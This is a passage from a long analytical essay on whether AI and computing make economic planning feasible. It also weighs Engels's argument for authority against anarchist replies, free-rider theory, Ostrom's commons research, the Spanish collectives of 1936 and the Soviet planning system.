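The problem Shalizi considered impossible had 12 billion quantities. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solving problems with up to 13.6 billion. If the number of rounds stays about the same, a problem a thousand times larger takes a thousand times as long, so if the smaller one takes five minutes, the larger one takes three and a half days.

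The record problem doesn't quite amount to a plan for the Soviet Union. It had about 41 billion nonzero entries, or three for each quantity. With Cockshott's hundred inputs per product, a plan with 12 billion quantities would need 1.2 trillion entries, about thirty times as many. Size isn't the only difficulty, because the same software failed to solve one of eleven standard test problems, though all were far smaller than the record.

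Fixed costs are a harder difficulty. In Shalizi's example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew, fuel and a runway however few people are on board. The solution to a linear program may include three-tenths of a flight. Planners can compare flying with not flying for one route, but forty such choices allow more than a trillion combinations. Airlines use software that rules out most combinations without checking each one, and it often works well. No known method quickly finds the best combination for every large problem, which is a reason to expect a good plan instead of the best one, though markets don't find the best one either.

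Moreno-Casas and colleagues think that computing fails for a deeper reason. They apply Hayek's argument that no mind can fully explain itself, since a model must be more complex than the thing it models. A planner is part of the economy, so it can't have a complete model of an economy that contains its own plan. This is probably true, but the same argument would rule out planning by large companies, whose forecasts also affect the markets they forecast. Companies plan anyway, with incomplete models. The useful part of the objection is that people react to plans. If the planning office announces that flour will be short in March, bakers will hoard it in February.

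### Turning know-how into property

*Mathematical Optimization and the Economic Calculation Problem*, an essay from the market-anarchist group C4SS, uses linear programming to distinguish calculation from the knowledge it requires. A builder in a market and a builder under a plan could run the same program to decide how much concrete to use. The first would enter prices, and the second would enter hours of labour, survey answers or an index of scarcity. The essay argues that these substitutes record people's wishes less accurately than prices do, so a better solver would still be working from inaccurate values.

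Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI can capture much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought would never reach the centre. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. The managers can put effort into things that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbours like to eat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to work out who should own the cafés so that everyone has the best incentives to make an effort.

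The answer depends on how the three divide their earnings. Each person's share is the value they add when the three arrive one at a time, averaged over the six possible orders. The managers can't work together without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters adds only what she could earn alone. She arrives before headquarters in three of the orders, after headquarters but before the other manager in one, and last in two.

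Suppose that an extra week of learning would add £6,000 to what she and headquarters could earn from her café. Two numbers then matter:

- α is the fraction of the £6,000 that she could earn from her café without headquarters.
- λ is the number of times more valuable her week becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together.

If she owns her café, she gets £1,000 (a sixth of £6,000) plus £3,000 × α (half of what she could earn alone). If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone, but her sixth grows to £1,000 × λ. Her share from arriving last is the same in both cases. So she has more reason to make the effort under central ownership if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is then certain to be better.

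| | Manager who can do little alone (α = 0.1) | Manager who can do a lot alone (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Her reward if she owns the café | £1,300 | £2,500 |
| Her reward if headquarters owns it and λ is 1.5 | £1,500 | £1,500 |
| λ above which central ownership is sure to win | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Central ownership can still win below these thresholds if the effort that headquarters makes matters much more than hers.

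None of this works while only the managers have the know-how. Headquarters may own the second café's ovens, but it can't use them without the second manager, so it can't coordinate the two cafés when only one manager is there. Central ownership then takes away the first manager's independence and gives nothing in return. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig regard this as Hayek's argument in mathematical form. The argument no longer holds if the company can record sales, conversations and working habits and train an AI model on them, because the company then owns what the managers know and the formula applies again.

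AI also lets headquarters track more places. Suppose a company has 100 cafés, α is 0.1, and headquarters can track only 50. The model's threshold for λ is then about 2.2. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, the threshold falls to 1.1.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a system at headquarters to tell each branch when to mix dough, call in staff and give out free samples. One of its founders said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." From 1987 Walmart linked its shops by satellite to headquarters, where managers chose what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent now.

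This evidence fits the model, but much of it is older than modern AI, and mergers or cheap loans could also have made shops bigger. It also concerns companies that buy flour at market prices and lose customers to rivals when they make mistakes. The model assumes that everyone can measure value in pounds, and Mises said a socialist planner would lack such a measure.

### Know-how can travel outward too

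In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that AI will mainly help the centre. He points out that in a chain of cafés, headquarters often holds the hard-won knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while the branch follows a manual. If AI can copy a manager's know-how, it can also copy that of headquarters, so a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage her stock without joining a chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams working without it.

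In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, Goldfarb is saying that AI raises α. If it raises α from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold for central ownership rises from 1.3 to 2.5. The model alone therefore can't be used to predict whether AI will lead to more or less central ownership, since that depends on whether AI adds more to coordination or to what people can do alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but expect the gains from coordination to be larger wherever the parts of a business depend heavily on one another, which seems more likely for a railway than for a restaurant.

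### Knowledge that comes from choosing

Economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek have a reply that doesn't depend on who owns the data. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which already exists and a machine can collect, from knowledge that arises only when people act and trade.

He borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone asked her what she would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, she wouldn't know. At an airport, she can refill a bottle for free or buy a can for $1.99. After walking five miles beside a lake on a hot day, she can buy one at a café for $1.49. She finds out what the can is worth to her only when she faces one of these choices. On this view, a planner can't collect her preference beforehand because it doesn't exist yet.

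Davidson also assumes that AI looks only backward, can't generalise beyond its training data and can't act as an entrepreneur. He quotes the economists Lambert and Fegley (2023), who argued that the data used to train AI "are entirely that of the past", but human entrepreneurs also learn only from the past. Davidson's assumptions are now out of date. AI has since proved mathematical conjectures that had defeated people for decades, so it can produce things that were not in its training data.

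Davidson's claim about choosing holds however capable the machine is, because it concerns the customer's mind. But it proves less than Davidson thinks, because people can often forecast things that don't exist yet, such as tomorrow's rain or the walker's choice at the café. An AI with data on thousands of people walking in the heat may predict her choice better than she can.

But such forecasts need continual data on people's real choices. If the planners closed the cafés and sent everyone the drinks that a model predicted, the records of what people choose would soon be out of date, and nobody could tell. A planner therefore needs shops where people can refuse what is on offer. Lange's scheme has them, and so does Cockshott and Cottrell's, in which the plan moves labour toward the goods that people buy. Kiesling's example counts against replacing customers with predictions, which neither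 scheme does.

The objection is stronger against planners who choose what to invent. An AI planner could try out many new products, perhaps more than a market would, but unlike rival investors, it would judge them all by the same standards.

### Getting honest reports

Even when the figures a planner needs exist, the people who have them may prefer to keep them quiet. AI can help catch some lies. If a steel mill exaggerates how much steel it uses, inspectors can check its claim against similar mills, its electricity bill and the weight of the lorries at its gate. They will have more trouble finding out how much the mill could make if everyone tried harder, because the records show only what people did.

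Economists have also designed rules that give people a reason to tell the truth. Suppose three workshops want the same crane, which is worth £900 to the first, £700 to the second and £400 to the third. The office gives it to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid truthfully, the first workshop gets the crane for £700 and gains £200. If the second instead bids £1,000, it gets the crane but pays £900 and loses £200. No workshop can gain by lying on its own. But the rule works only if bidders care how much they pay, and a manager who spends the state's money and keeps none of what he saves has little reason to bid honestly.

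*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* simulates audits instead, with 1,500 applicants who ask for supplies and either tell the truth or overstate their needs by 15 to 140 per cent. Each applicant's allocation is their request divided by the average request, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the request and an auditor's estimate. Applicants whose requests are more than 24 per cent off the estimate lose a further 38 per cent of the allocation. The audit caught 91 per cent of the liars, and lying left them worse off on average.

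But everybody lied at once in this test, which pushed up the average request and cancelled most of the gain. Someone who lies alone gains more. Under the paper's formula, an applicant with average needs and an accurate auditor scores 1 for an honest request, about 1.18 for asking for 20 per cent more, after a small penalty, and only 0.8 for asking for 40 per cent more. A sensible liar therefore stays just under the limit. Once applicants realise this, most requests will be about a fifth too high, and an office that cuts them all by a fifth will punish whoever was honest.

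Tighter audits would reduce the problem, but people would have to carry them out in every workshop and perhaps every kitchen. *Automating away the centre* (2025) lists computing, data, constant change and the choice of goals as problems for algorithmic planning. It identifies reliance on bureaucracy as the greatest danger, because the offices running such a system could slowly turn it into something like Soviet rule, a danger similar to the one Bakunin saw in state engineers.

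### A planner beats a market, in a simulation

The same 2026 paper, by Ricardo Alonzo Fernández Salguero, tests a planner and a market in the same simulated economy of 150 industries. The planner's demand figures have an average error of about 3 per cent. It uses Leontief's formula to work out total output and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. A third system is a market with stronger insurance against shortages. A separate program scores all three on eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, and averages the scores under many weightings.

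| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Market with more insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten economies in the main test | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The planner won in every economy and under every weighting. It still won when another program searched for the conditions that would hurt it most. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent under the market.

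Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better, because the design favoured the planner in several ways. The program assigned each firm to an industry at random. In the example he checked, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm and new firms could not enter, while the planner supplied every industry. Only the planner used the table showing which goods go into making others. It also received an average of each region's hidden information, the kind of knowledge Hayek said a planner would struggle to get. The program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero, so no test could find any.

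The scoring also compared the planner's total output with what people wanted for their own use. In the steel-and-grain economy, this would count all 90 units of steel as delivered, although half go back into production. One advantage for the market is that its firms can produce without buying any materials.

In the simulation, the planner supplies every industry while two-fifths of the market's industries have no producer, so the planner's win is unsurprising. Running it a hundred more times gave the same winner, as expected when the rules stay the same. A fairer version would give both sides the same production methods, let new firms enter, and make planners pay for new factories and wait for them to be built. The paper does support its remark that computing is no longer the main obstacle, since its largest test of the planning arithmetic, with 2,600 industries, took less than a hundredth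 of a second.

### Computers for everyone else

Better computing removes an objection that only planners of whole economies faced, so in one respect they gain the most. But firms and federations can use the same machines, and first-order methods suit them well because, in principle, each workshop could keep its production recipes to itself. It would reply to a list of prices with the amounts it would make and use, and the centre would need only the totals. Albert and Hahnel's facilitation board does roughly this, and an anarchist federation could run the same program just to pass these messages. The program would find a workable plan without anyone collecting all the knowledge in one place, but it wouldn't make a town accept its part of the plan or stop a workshop from asking for more timber than it needs.

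Trade between pairs of people can also do some of the computing. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that such trade can come close to balanced prices in a time that grows with the square of the problem's size. An economy a thousand times larger would then take a million times as long, compared with 30 billion times for the central methods of 2012. The result depends on who happened to trade with whom first, so it may not be the one a planner or anyone else would choose.

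Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that a centre has an advantage because it needs fewer lines of communication. By their count, 100 cafés need 100 links if each deals only with headquarters, but 9,900 if each deals with every other. This advantage matters a great deal when people have to make the calls, but less when software can negotiate cheaply. Computers may also make the economy harder to plan. If every shop can use AI to design its own products, there will be far more than Nove's 12 million, and the planning office will have to collect another set of figures for each new one.

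Markets can concentrate power too. In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, the economist Daron Acemoglu accepted that even a perfect AI planner would concentrate power dangerously, but asked whether markets would keep information dispersed when a few companies control the leading AI systems. Goldfarb offers Amazon and Shopify as examples of platforms that give small sellers powerful tools. The sellers make their own decisions, but the platforms set the terms. Goldfarb expects competition and openly available models to limit that control. If they don't, a company that rents planning software to a federation of free towns might be able to change the prices, the rules or the answers, and the federation's delegates would have no power to remove it.

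## Can large-scale cooperation do without command?

A federation of towns could use the same planning software as a ministry, but a plan only works if people do their part. In *On Authority*, written in 1872, Engels argued that this always takes authority, and that anarchists were mistaken if they expected to abolish it. He defined authority as "the imposition of the will of another upon ours". He then imagined a society in which the capitalists had gone and the workers owned everything, as his opponents wished, and asked whether authority would have disappeared or only changed its form.

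### The mill, the railway and the ship

Engels's main example was a cotton mill, which he knew well because his family owned some. The cotton goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, while an engineer tends the steam engine and other workers carry materials about. Nobody can spin while the engine is off, so the workers must agree on their hours and all keep to them. Questions about materials and methods come up all day in every room. A delegate or a majority vote can settle them, but in both cases the individual worker has to give way. Engels suggested adapting the inscription on Dante's gate of hell for the factory door, to tell those who entered to leave all autonomy behind.

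Railways also need fixed times to prevent collisions, and passengers have to obey the staff. Engels's last example was a ship in danger on the high seas, where everyone's life depends on everyone instantly obeying one person.

Engels's definition of authority covers much that people don't usually call authority. Suppose 200 mill workers vote on when to start, and 120 choose six o'clock while 80 prefer seven. For Engels, the vote imposes a will on the 80, who must now start at six. Even a worker who voted for six is subject to the timetable on mornings when he would rather stay in bed. Some anarchists told Engels that their delegates would hold only a commission, with no authority. He answered that calling authority a commission did not change what it was.

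### Agreement and command

The usual anarchist answer is that Engels confused keeping an agreement with being governed. Anarchist Writers, in *Didn't Engels refute anarchism in "On Authority"?*, a chapter of *An Anarchist FAQ*, argue that by his logic only a hermit could be free. They quote George Barrett, an early twentieth-century British anarchist, who imagined arranging to go for a walk with a friend. Both must turn up at the agreed time, but neither has lost any freedom. If Barrett instead forced his friend to come because he had decided the exercise would do him good, he would be governing him.

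Malatesta made a similar distinction between a government, to which people hand over the power to decide for them, and an administrator, to whom they delegate a job. A mill's engineer may tell everyone when to shut off the steam, but the workers who appointed her can remove her.

*"On Authority" 150 Years Later*, a line-by-line anarchist reading of Engels's essay, distinguishes three kinds of "imposition". Circumstances can constrain people, as when rain drives them indoors. People's wishes can conflict, as when one flatmate plays music while the other wants quiet. One person can also dominate another, as when a master holds a slave by force. Engels's steam engine is an example of the first kind and his majority vote of the second, but anarchists object to the third.

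The distinction is real, but how much it matters depends on what happens to people who disagree. If the 80 late risers can easily find work elsewhere, the vote binds them about as much as a chess club's rules bind its members. If the mill offers the only work in the valley, they are no freer to refuse than Kropotkin's workers without land or tools. Kropotkin also accepted that an association could expel people who kept disrupting its work, which may be fair but is done without their agreement.

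Anarchists also deny that command keeps factories running. When workers "work to rule", they follow the regulations and their managers' orders exactly and do nothing more. Production soon stalls, because it normally depends on workers fixing small problems without being told to. Anarchist Writers add the case of the Soviet railways, which Trotsky put under military discipline in September 1920. Local staff became afraid to act without instructions, and the network collapsed that winter. It had also been through six years of war, so discipline was hardly the only cause. These cases show that command depends on workers' own judgement, but not that workers could manage without a shared plan such as a timetable.

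A better objection, from the French writer Cornelius Castoriadis, is that managers choose machines partly for the control they give over workers, so the "despotism" that Engels saw in steam was partly a choice. Steam mills drove all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts. After factories switched to small electric motors in the early twentieth century, one room could work while another stopped. Engels himself wrote in 1878 that under socialism productive labour would become a means of freeing people, which is hard to reconcile with his motto for the factory door.

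### What is left of Engels's argument

Engels wrote that if his opponents only wanted to limit authority to what production makes unavoidable, "we could understand each other". On those terms, much of the disagreement is about where the limit lies, and his case for authority is strongest where people have no time to discuss what to do.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that a mistake spreads before anyone can stop it. Chemical plants and power grids are examples, and two trains on a single track are a simpler one. A driver who sees a red signal must stop without asking the signaller why, even if he thinks she has made a mistake.

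When cooperation does need command, people can still agree beforehand on who will give orders, and about what. Pirate crews in the early eighteenth century elected their captains and could depose them. The captain had absolute command when the ship was fighting, chasing or being chased, and the majority decided almost everything else. The person who gives the order need not be the most senior. Researchers who studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s found that even a very junior sailor could halt landings after spotting a danger on the deck.

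Instant obedience doesn't require a permanent ruler. But Engels was right that somebody still has to obey in the moment, even if the captain is called a delegate. Somebody must also decide when the emergency begins and ends, and a captain who can declare one has a reason to prolong it. Pirate crews could vote such a captain out, which worked partly because the whole crew could see whether anyone was still chasing them.

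### Ten people and a shared cost

Everyone in Engels's mill wants the cotton spun. Cooperation is harder when each person would rather let the others do the work.

Suppose ten neighbours can each pay £1 a week to keep a shared ditch clear, and every pound spent is worth 30p to each of the ten, whether or not they paid. If all ten pay, each gets £3 of benefit for £1, a gain of £2. If one refuses while the other nine pay, he gains £2.70.

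| How many of the other nine pay | Gain from paying | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | £2.00 | £2.70 |
| Three | £0.20 | £0.90 |
| None | –£0.70 | £0 |

Each person is 70p better off refusing, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and nobody gains anything, although each could have gained £2. Economists use the term "free rider" for someone who enjoys a benefit that others pay for.

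The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made a famous argument for the state. He thought everyone would be better off if all kept the peace, but that nobody has enough reason to do so alone, so people need a ruler who can make them. The political theorist Michael Taylor, in his *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'* (1987), calls this the most persuasive justification of the state, because in it the state only makes people do what serves their common interest.

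Taylor's reply starts from the fact that neighbours meet again. Suppose each of the ten pays as long as everyone else paid last week, and stops for good if anyone didn't. Let δ be the chance that there will be another week. Someone who keeps paying can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

Someone who refuses gets £2.70 once and then nothing. Someone who keeps paying gets £2 a week, for an expected total of £2 / (1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another week. Paying is at least as good as refusing when δ is at least 0.7 / 2.7, or about 0.26. If there is an even chance of another week, paying brings an expected £4, compared with £2.70 for refusing.

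Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, gives the general condition for N people when each pound produces a total benefit of r pounds, shared equally:

δ ≥ (N − r) / ((N − 1) × r)

In the book, δ measures how much people care about the next round compared with this one, and the chance that the next round takes place affects the calculation in the same way. With ten people and a total benefit of 3, the formula again gives 7/27.

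Even a high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation. If all ten refuse every week, no single person gains by starting to pay, so universal refusal is always stable too. Taylor suggests that a few people who pay out of kindness or principle may start cooperation, because others will join once enough people are paying.

### When the group is large

If a thousand people share the ditch and each pound still produces £3 of benefit in total, the formula gives 0.33, only a little more than for ten people. The arithmetic therefore doesn't explain why cooperation is difficult in large groups.

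The threat that everyone will stop paying if one person does is hard to sustain in a large group. It works only if people know whether the others paid and are prepared to carry it out. Suppose each person forgets to pay one week in a hundred. Ten people will all remember in about 90 per cent of weeks, but a thousand will all remember in only about one week in 23,000, so the arrangement would collapse almost at once. If the group decides to overlook a few missing payments, each person can plan to be one of those who don't pay. Taylor proves that when everyone is willing to carry on with somebody missing, each person always does better by refusing.

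Some members of a large group can still cooperate. Suppose there are a hundred people, each pound contributed produces £5 of benefit shared equally among them, and δ is 0.9. Under Taylor's conditions, 23 people can keep paying, each ready to stop if any of the others stops, while the remaining 77 never pay. Each of the 23 gains 15p a week and each of the 77 gains £1.15. Everyone would rather be among the 77, so people may hold out in the hope that others will pay, and the group of 23 may never form.

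Taylor concludes that cooperation becomes less likely as numbers grow, mainly because people find it harder to see what the others are doing. It works best in small groups with stable membership. Most communities also need rewards and penalties, such as praise or shaming, but members can apply these to one another without a central authority. Taylor borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a very large group can work as a federation of branches small enough for members to feel such pressure. A thousand people could form a hundred groups of ten, which would then have to monitor one another. A hundred is still a large number, but much easier to manage than a thousand.

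Taylor says he has no positive theory of anarchy. He set out to refute the argument that free riding makes the state necessary, and he succeeds for small, stable groups.

### Fisheries, forests and irrigation

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to every herdsman. Each herdsman gets all the milk and meat from an extra animal but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so the herdsmen keep adding animals until the pasture fails. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could save such land.

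The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues read more than 500 case studies of how people used shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, and compared the ones with enough detail. Over 70 per cent of the irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves performed well, against about 40 per cent of those that governments ran. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had made their own rules about who could fish and how. In laboratory experiments, strangers took far too much from a common pool when they could not communicate. Letting them talk reduced the damage, though nobody could enforce what they had agreed.

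Ostrom's team found no group that used the threat in the ditch example, where everyone stops cooperating for good after a single refusal. Users watched one another and punished offenders, often mildly at first. Ostrom had hoped to find specific rules that went with success, but the rules varied too much from place to place. In 1990 she described eight broader features of lasting arrangements, which she called design principles.

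Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 later studies, which contained 77 detailed cases. They split three of the principles in two. The table shows how often each feature was present in the cases that gave enough information.

| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
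|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to what users put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Somebody monitors use | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
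| Penalties grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government accepts the users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The largest difference is whether monitors answer to the users. In Nepal, the villagers who used the Jylachitti forest hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. At the nearby Dhulikhel forest, local authorities paid the guards, and people were beginning to cut too much. Some systems hardly need guards. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water one section of land at a time, so neighbours can see anyone who takes too much.

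This evidence is good but not neutral, since the reviewers worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments on the manuscript. They also relied on other researchers' descriptions of what had succeeded. A feature can be correlated with success or failure without causing it. In a study of 95 Indian forests, for example, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Several studies found that cooperation weakened as communities became more connected to cities and markets. Taylor and Sara Singleton argued that the principles leave out the most important factor, that the users are already a community whose members can hurt one another.

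These cases give anarchists a lot of support, but they still involve compulsion. Users fine one another and keep outsiders off their fishing grounds without the outsiders' agreement. Irrigators in New Mexico still share water under agreements that territorial courts reached over a century ago. The layers of organisation also have the weakest support in the table. Most anarchists would want these layers to be links between equal groups, but the figures combine such links with ties to a government above.

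### Many centres of decision

Ostrom and her husband, Vincent Ostrom, favoured polycentric governance, in which several partly independent decision-making centres have overlapping tasks. These centres may include governments, companies and associations of users. Ostrom did not want to abolish the state, nor did she think one government should run everything.

In the 1970s her team compared police forces in American cities, where reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones. They found no case in which a large centralised department did better across a range of measures than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. The best size depended on the task, though, and having only a few providers was more efficient for radio communications and crime laboratories. Because police departments run on command inside, these studies are evidence against one big centre but tell us little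 about whether people can manage without orders.

Her earlier work on water in California is closer to the anarchists' question. Companies and cities were pumping so much from a shared underground basin near the coast that seawater was leaking in. They met in a private association to study the problem, went to court over who could pump how much, and then asked the legislature and the voters for a special public district to refill the basin. Much of this was negotiation between equals, but a company that refused to negotiate could expect to face the others in court, and that threat probably made companies more willing to talk.

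### The Spanish collectives

The largest attempt to run an economy on anarchist lines began in July 1936, when army officers rose against the Spanish Republic and armed workers helped defeat them in Barcelona. Members of the CNT, the anarchist trade union federation, took over the trams, textile mills and most of the city's large factories. In rural Aragon, villagers pooled land and tools, and many villages replaced money with coupons or rations.

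Nobody knows exactly how many people took part in Aragon's collectives. At a congress in February 1937, delegates from Aragon represented about 275 villages and roughly 140,000 members. Later anarchist accounts give about 450 collectives and more than 400,000 people, which would be most of the population of the Republican-held part of the region.

The output figures are mixed. By the anarchists' count, Barcelona's trams carried about 184 million passengers in 1936 and 234 million in 1937. Refugees were arriving and petrol was scarce, so the trams would probably have been fuller under any management. The Republic's agriculture ministry reported that in 1937 the wheat crop rose by about a fifth in Aragon and fell by about a fifth in Catalonia, which had fewer rural collectives. That is encouraging for the collectives, but one harvest in two regions is weak evidence. Catalan industrial output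 fell by roughly a third within months of the uprising and went on falling. The factories had lost customers in Nationalist-held Spain and were short of cotton and coal, so the fall can't be blamed on workers' management alone.

Historians disagree most about how freely people joined the collectives. Anarchist writers such as Gaston Leval, who visited many of them, stressed that small farmers could usually stay out and keep as much land as they could work themselves. Julián Casanova, a historian of Aragon, emphasises that collectives spread there after armed anarchist columns arrived from Catalonia. Ronald Fraser, who interviewed hundreds of survivors, concluded that nobody needed to force villagers to join at gunpoint, because they knew that suspected fascists were being shot. He also found villagers who had joined gladly. Noam Chomsky complained in 1969 that liberal historians had barely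 noticed the revolution because they disliked popular movements that escaped control from above.

In August 1937 the Republic sent a division under the Communist commander Enrique Líster to break up the Aragon collectives. Many peasants took back their land at once, which suggests they had not wanted to join. Others rebuilt their collectives after the troops eased off, when they no longer had militias to fear. A Communist official in charge of land reform later admitted that the break-up had damaged farm work.

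The factories had problems Engels would have recognised. The American historian Michael Seidman found that many Barcelona workers came late, stayed away or pressed for higher pay, much as they had under the old owners. Union managers responded with piecework and stricter discipline. Seidman relies largely on the managers' complaints, which may be exaggerated, but his findings fit the free-rider problem in a large workforce. Leval objected that workers in prosperous firms kept the proceeds while others went short, which he called a kind of workers' capitalism.

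The militias also tried to do without command in the usual sense. Buenaventura Durruti, who led the best-known column, told his military adviser that discipline was essential but should be self-discipline. He described his post as a task the militias' committee had entrusted to him, which is close to the wording that had amused Engels. From late 1936 the government absorbed the militias into a regular army, and anarchists disagreed bitterly over whether to accept this.

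### Leaders without titles

An organisation can also have rulers after it abolishes formal positions. The American feminist Jo Freeman argued this in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, which began as a talk in 1970. She was responding to women's liberation groups in the United States that had rejected formal leaders. Freeman argued that people who work together for long always develop a structure, and that refusing to write it down only hides it.

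Suppose 20 women run a local group, and five of them are friends who discuss its plans over lunch on Fridays. The five arrive at Monday's meeting in agreement. The other 15 each speak for themselves and lose most of the arguments without knowing why. They can't vote the five out, because the five hold no office. Freeman thought informal elites like this were usually just friends who talked to each other, rather than conspiracies, and that this made them harder to challenge.

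She wanted groups to assign specific tasks to specific people by vote, hold them to account, rotate the jobs, and share information and equipment widely. Equipment should be shared because a member whose husband owns a printing press, for example, has influence over what the group can publish.

Anarchists have answered Freeman in different ways. In *The Tyranny of Tyranny*, Cathy Levine defended small groups based on friendship. She thought large formal organisations wore people out and copied the society they meant to change. Her argument is reasonable for a group of 20, which can split if the friends become overbearing, but it doesn't help people who run a railway. Other anarchists accept most of Freeman's list, which closely resembles the mandates and recall that anarchist federations already use. *"On Authority" 150 Years Later* quotes Renato Flores, a Marxist who thinks Freeman's essay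 exposes anarchism's weaknesses much better than Engels's does. Her criticism certainly applies to the secret allies Bakunin wanted to steer the revolution.

Elected officials can entrench themselves too, as Michels found among the German Social Democrats. Rotation reduces that danger, but it is harder in some jobs than in others. A group can change its chair every month. But a signaller needs long training, so a railway that rotated the job quickly would have more accidents, and one that didn't would come to depend on the few people who knew how to do it.

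## What planned economies achieved and what they cost

The Spanish collectives lasted less than three years, which is too short to show how such an economy would have developed. There is far more evidence about central planning. The Soviet Union ran a planned economy for about sixty years, and by 1980 roughly a third of the world's people lived under governments that had copied at least part of it.

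Each side in the dispute reads this history in its own favour. Market liberals see planners who lacked the facts, and anarchists see Bakunin's forecast of rule by experts come true. Many socialists blame war, poverty or Stalin. One way to sort out these claims is to ask who knew what in each failure. If honest, well-meaning planners would have made the same mistake, the problem was a lack of knowledge. If somebody had the facts and gained by hiding or ignoring them, the problem was bad incentives. If the rulers knew what was happening, or punished the people who told them, the problem was unchecked power.

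### How the Soviet plan worked

Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, which listed the planned sources and uses of a good. If mills, stockpiles and imports could supply 20 million tonnes of steel, and machine builders, railways, building sites and the army wanted 23 million, the planners had to close a gap of 3 million. They could give some users less or order more from the mills, but ordering more took more coal and ore and opened gaps in other balances. Lin explains in *Material Balances* that the planners rationed scarce goods by priority instead of raising their prices, and the industries that served consumers usually came last.

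Soviet planners drew up balances for fewer than 30,000 of some 12 million goods, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017). *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of what historians have found in Stalin's archives, reports that Gosplan's fullest balances in the early 1930s covered only thirty raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery.

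The planners lumped other goods together or left them out. A balance for men's footwear could add up while the shops had too many casual shoes and too few work boots. This was a failure of knowledge, since no office could have tracked 12 million goods by hand. But the targets also rewarded managers for ignoring what they knew their customers needed. Glassworks with targets in square metres made very thin panes, and Said describes tube mills with targets in tonnes that made thick tubes, so thin ones were always scarce.

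Managers and ministries bargained over targets, even after the year had begun. Historians who searched the ministries' archives found only one finished annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The rest were drafts, which almost any superior could change. The aviation minister complained in 1946 that it was "better to have one plan than to change it twenty times".

Factories also asked for far more supplies than they needed, and officials knew it. One official told his minister that factories had received 40 per cent of what they had requested and fulfilled 102 per cent of their plans. He found that the figures for the previous year were 40 and 103 per cent. Another official gave one branch 100 units and a second branch 90, and planned to swap the amounts the next quarter and "see what happens".

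Soviet planners usually set each year's target slightly above the previous year's result. Officials called this planning "from the achieved level", and economists call it the ratchet. For example, a mill might be able to make 120 units a year and have a target of 100, with planners setting each new target 3 per cent above the last year's output. If the manager makes 120, he earns his bonus but then faces a target of 123.6, which he can never meet. If he makes only enough to meet his target each year, he can earn the bonus for seven years before the target passes 120. Over those years, the mill makes about 74 fewer units than it could have.

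If planners had promised to leave a target alone for ten years, managers would have had no reason to believe them. Gregory and Harrison trace this to Stalin's refusal to bind himself to fixed rules. The archives support Hayek's 1944 prediction that a planning state would have to keep deciding case by case, and they also show how much work this made for the rulers. One Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda. Stalin's colleagues passed decisions up to him because he could blame them for anything they decided themselves. In 1933 he complained that the paperwork was piling up to his chest, and a few weeks later he scolded the Politburo for not following his distribution of tractors exactly.

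Factories kept going partly by trading with one another without permission, in one case for a suitcase of cigarettes. Ministers put up with this because managers could not meet their plans otherwise.

Stalin tried to make up for weak incentives with force. From June 1940, missing twenty minutes of work without permission was a crime. Managers then hid lateness to keep their workers' goodwill. In eight ministries in 1947, almost a third of a million workers left their jobs illegally, but the courts convicted fewer than 55,000. Officials who ran the labour camps concluded that prisoners produced too little to cover the cost of guarding them.

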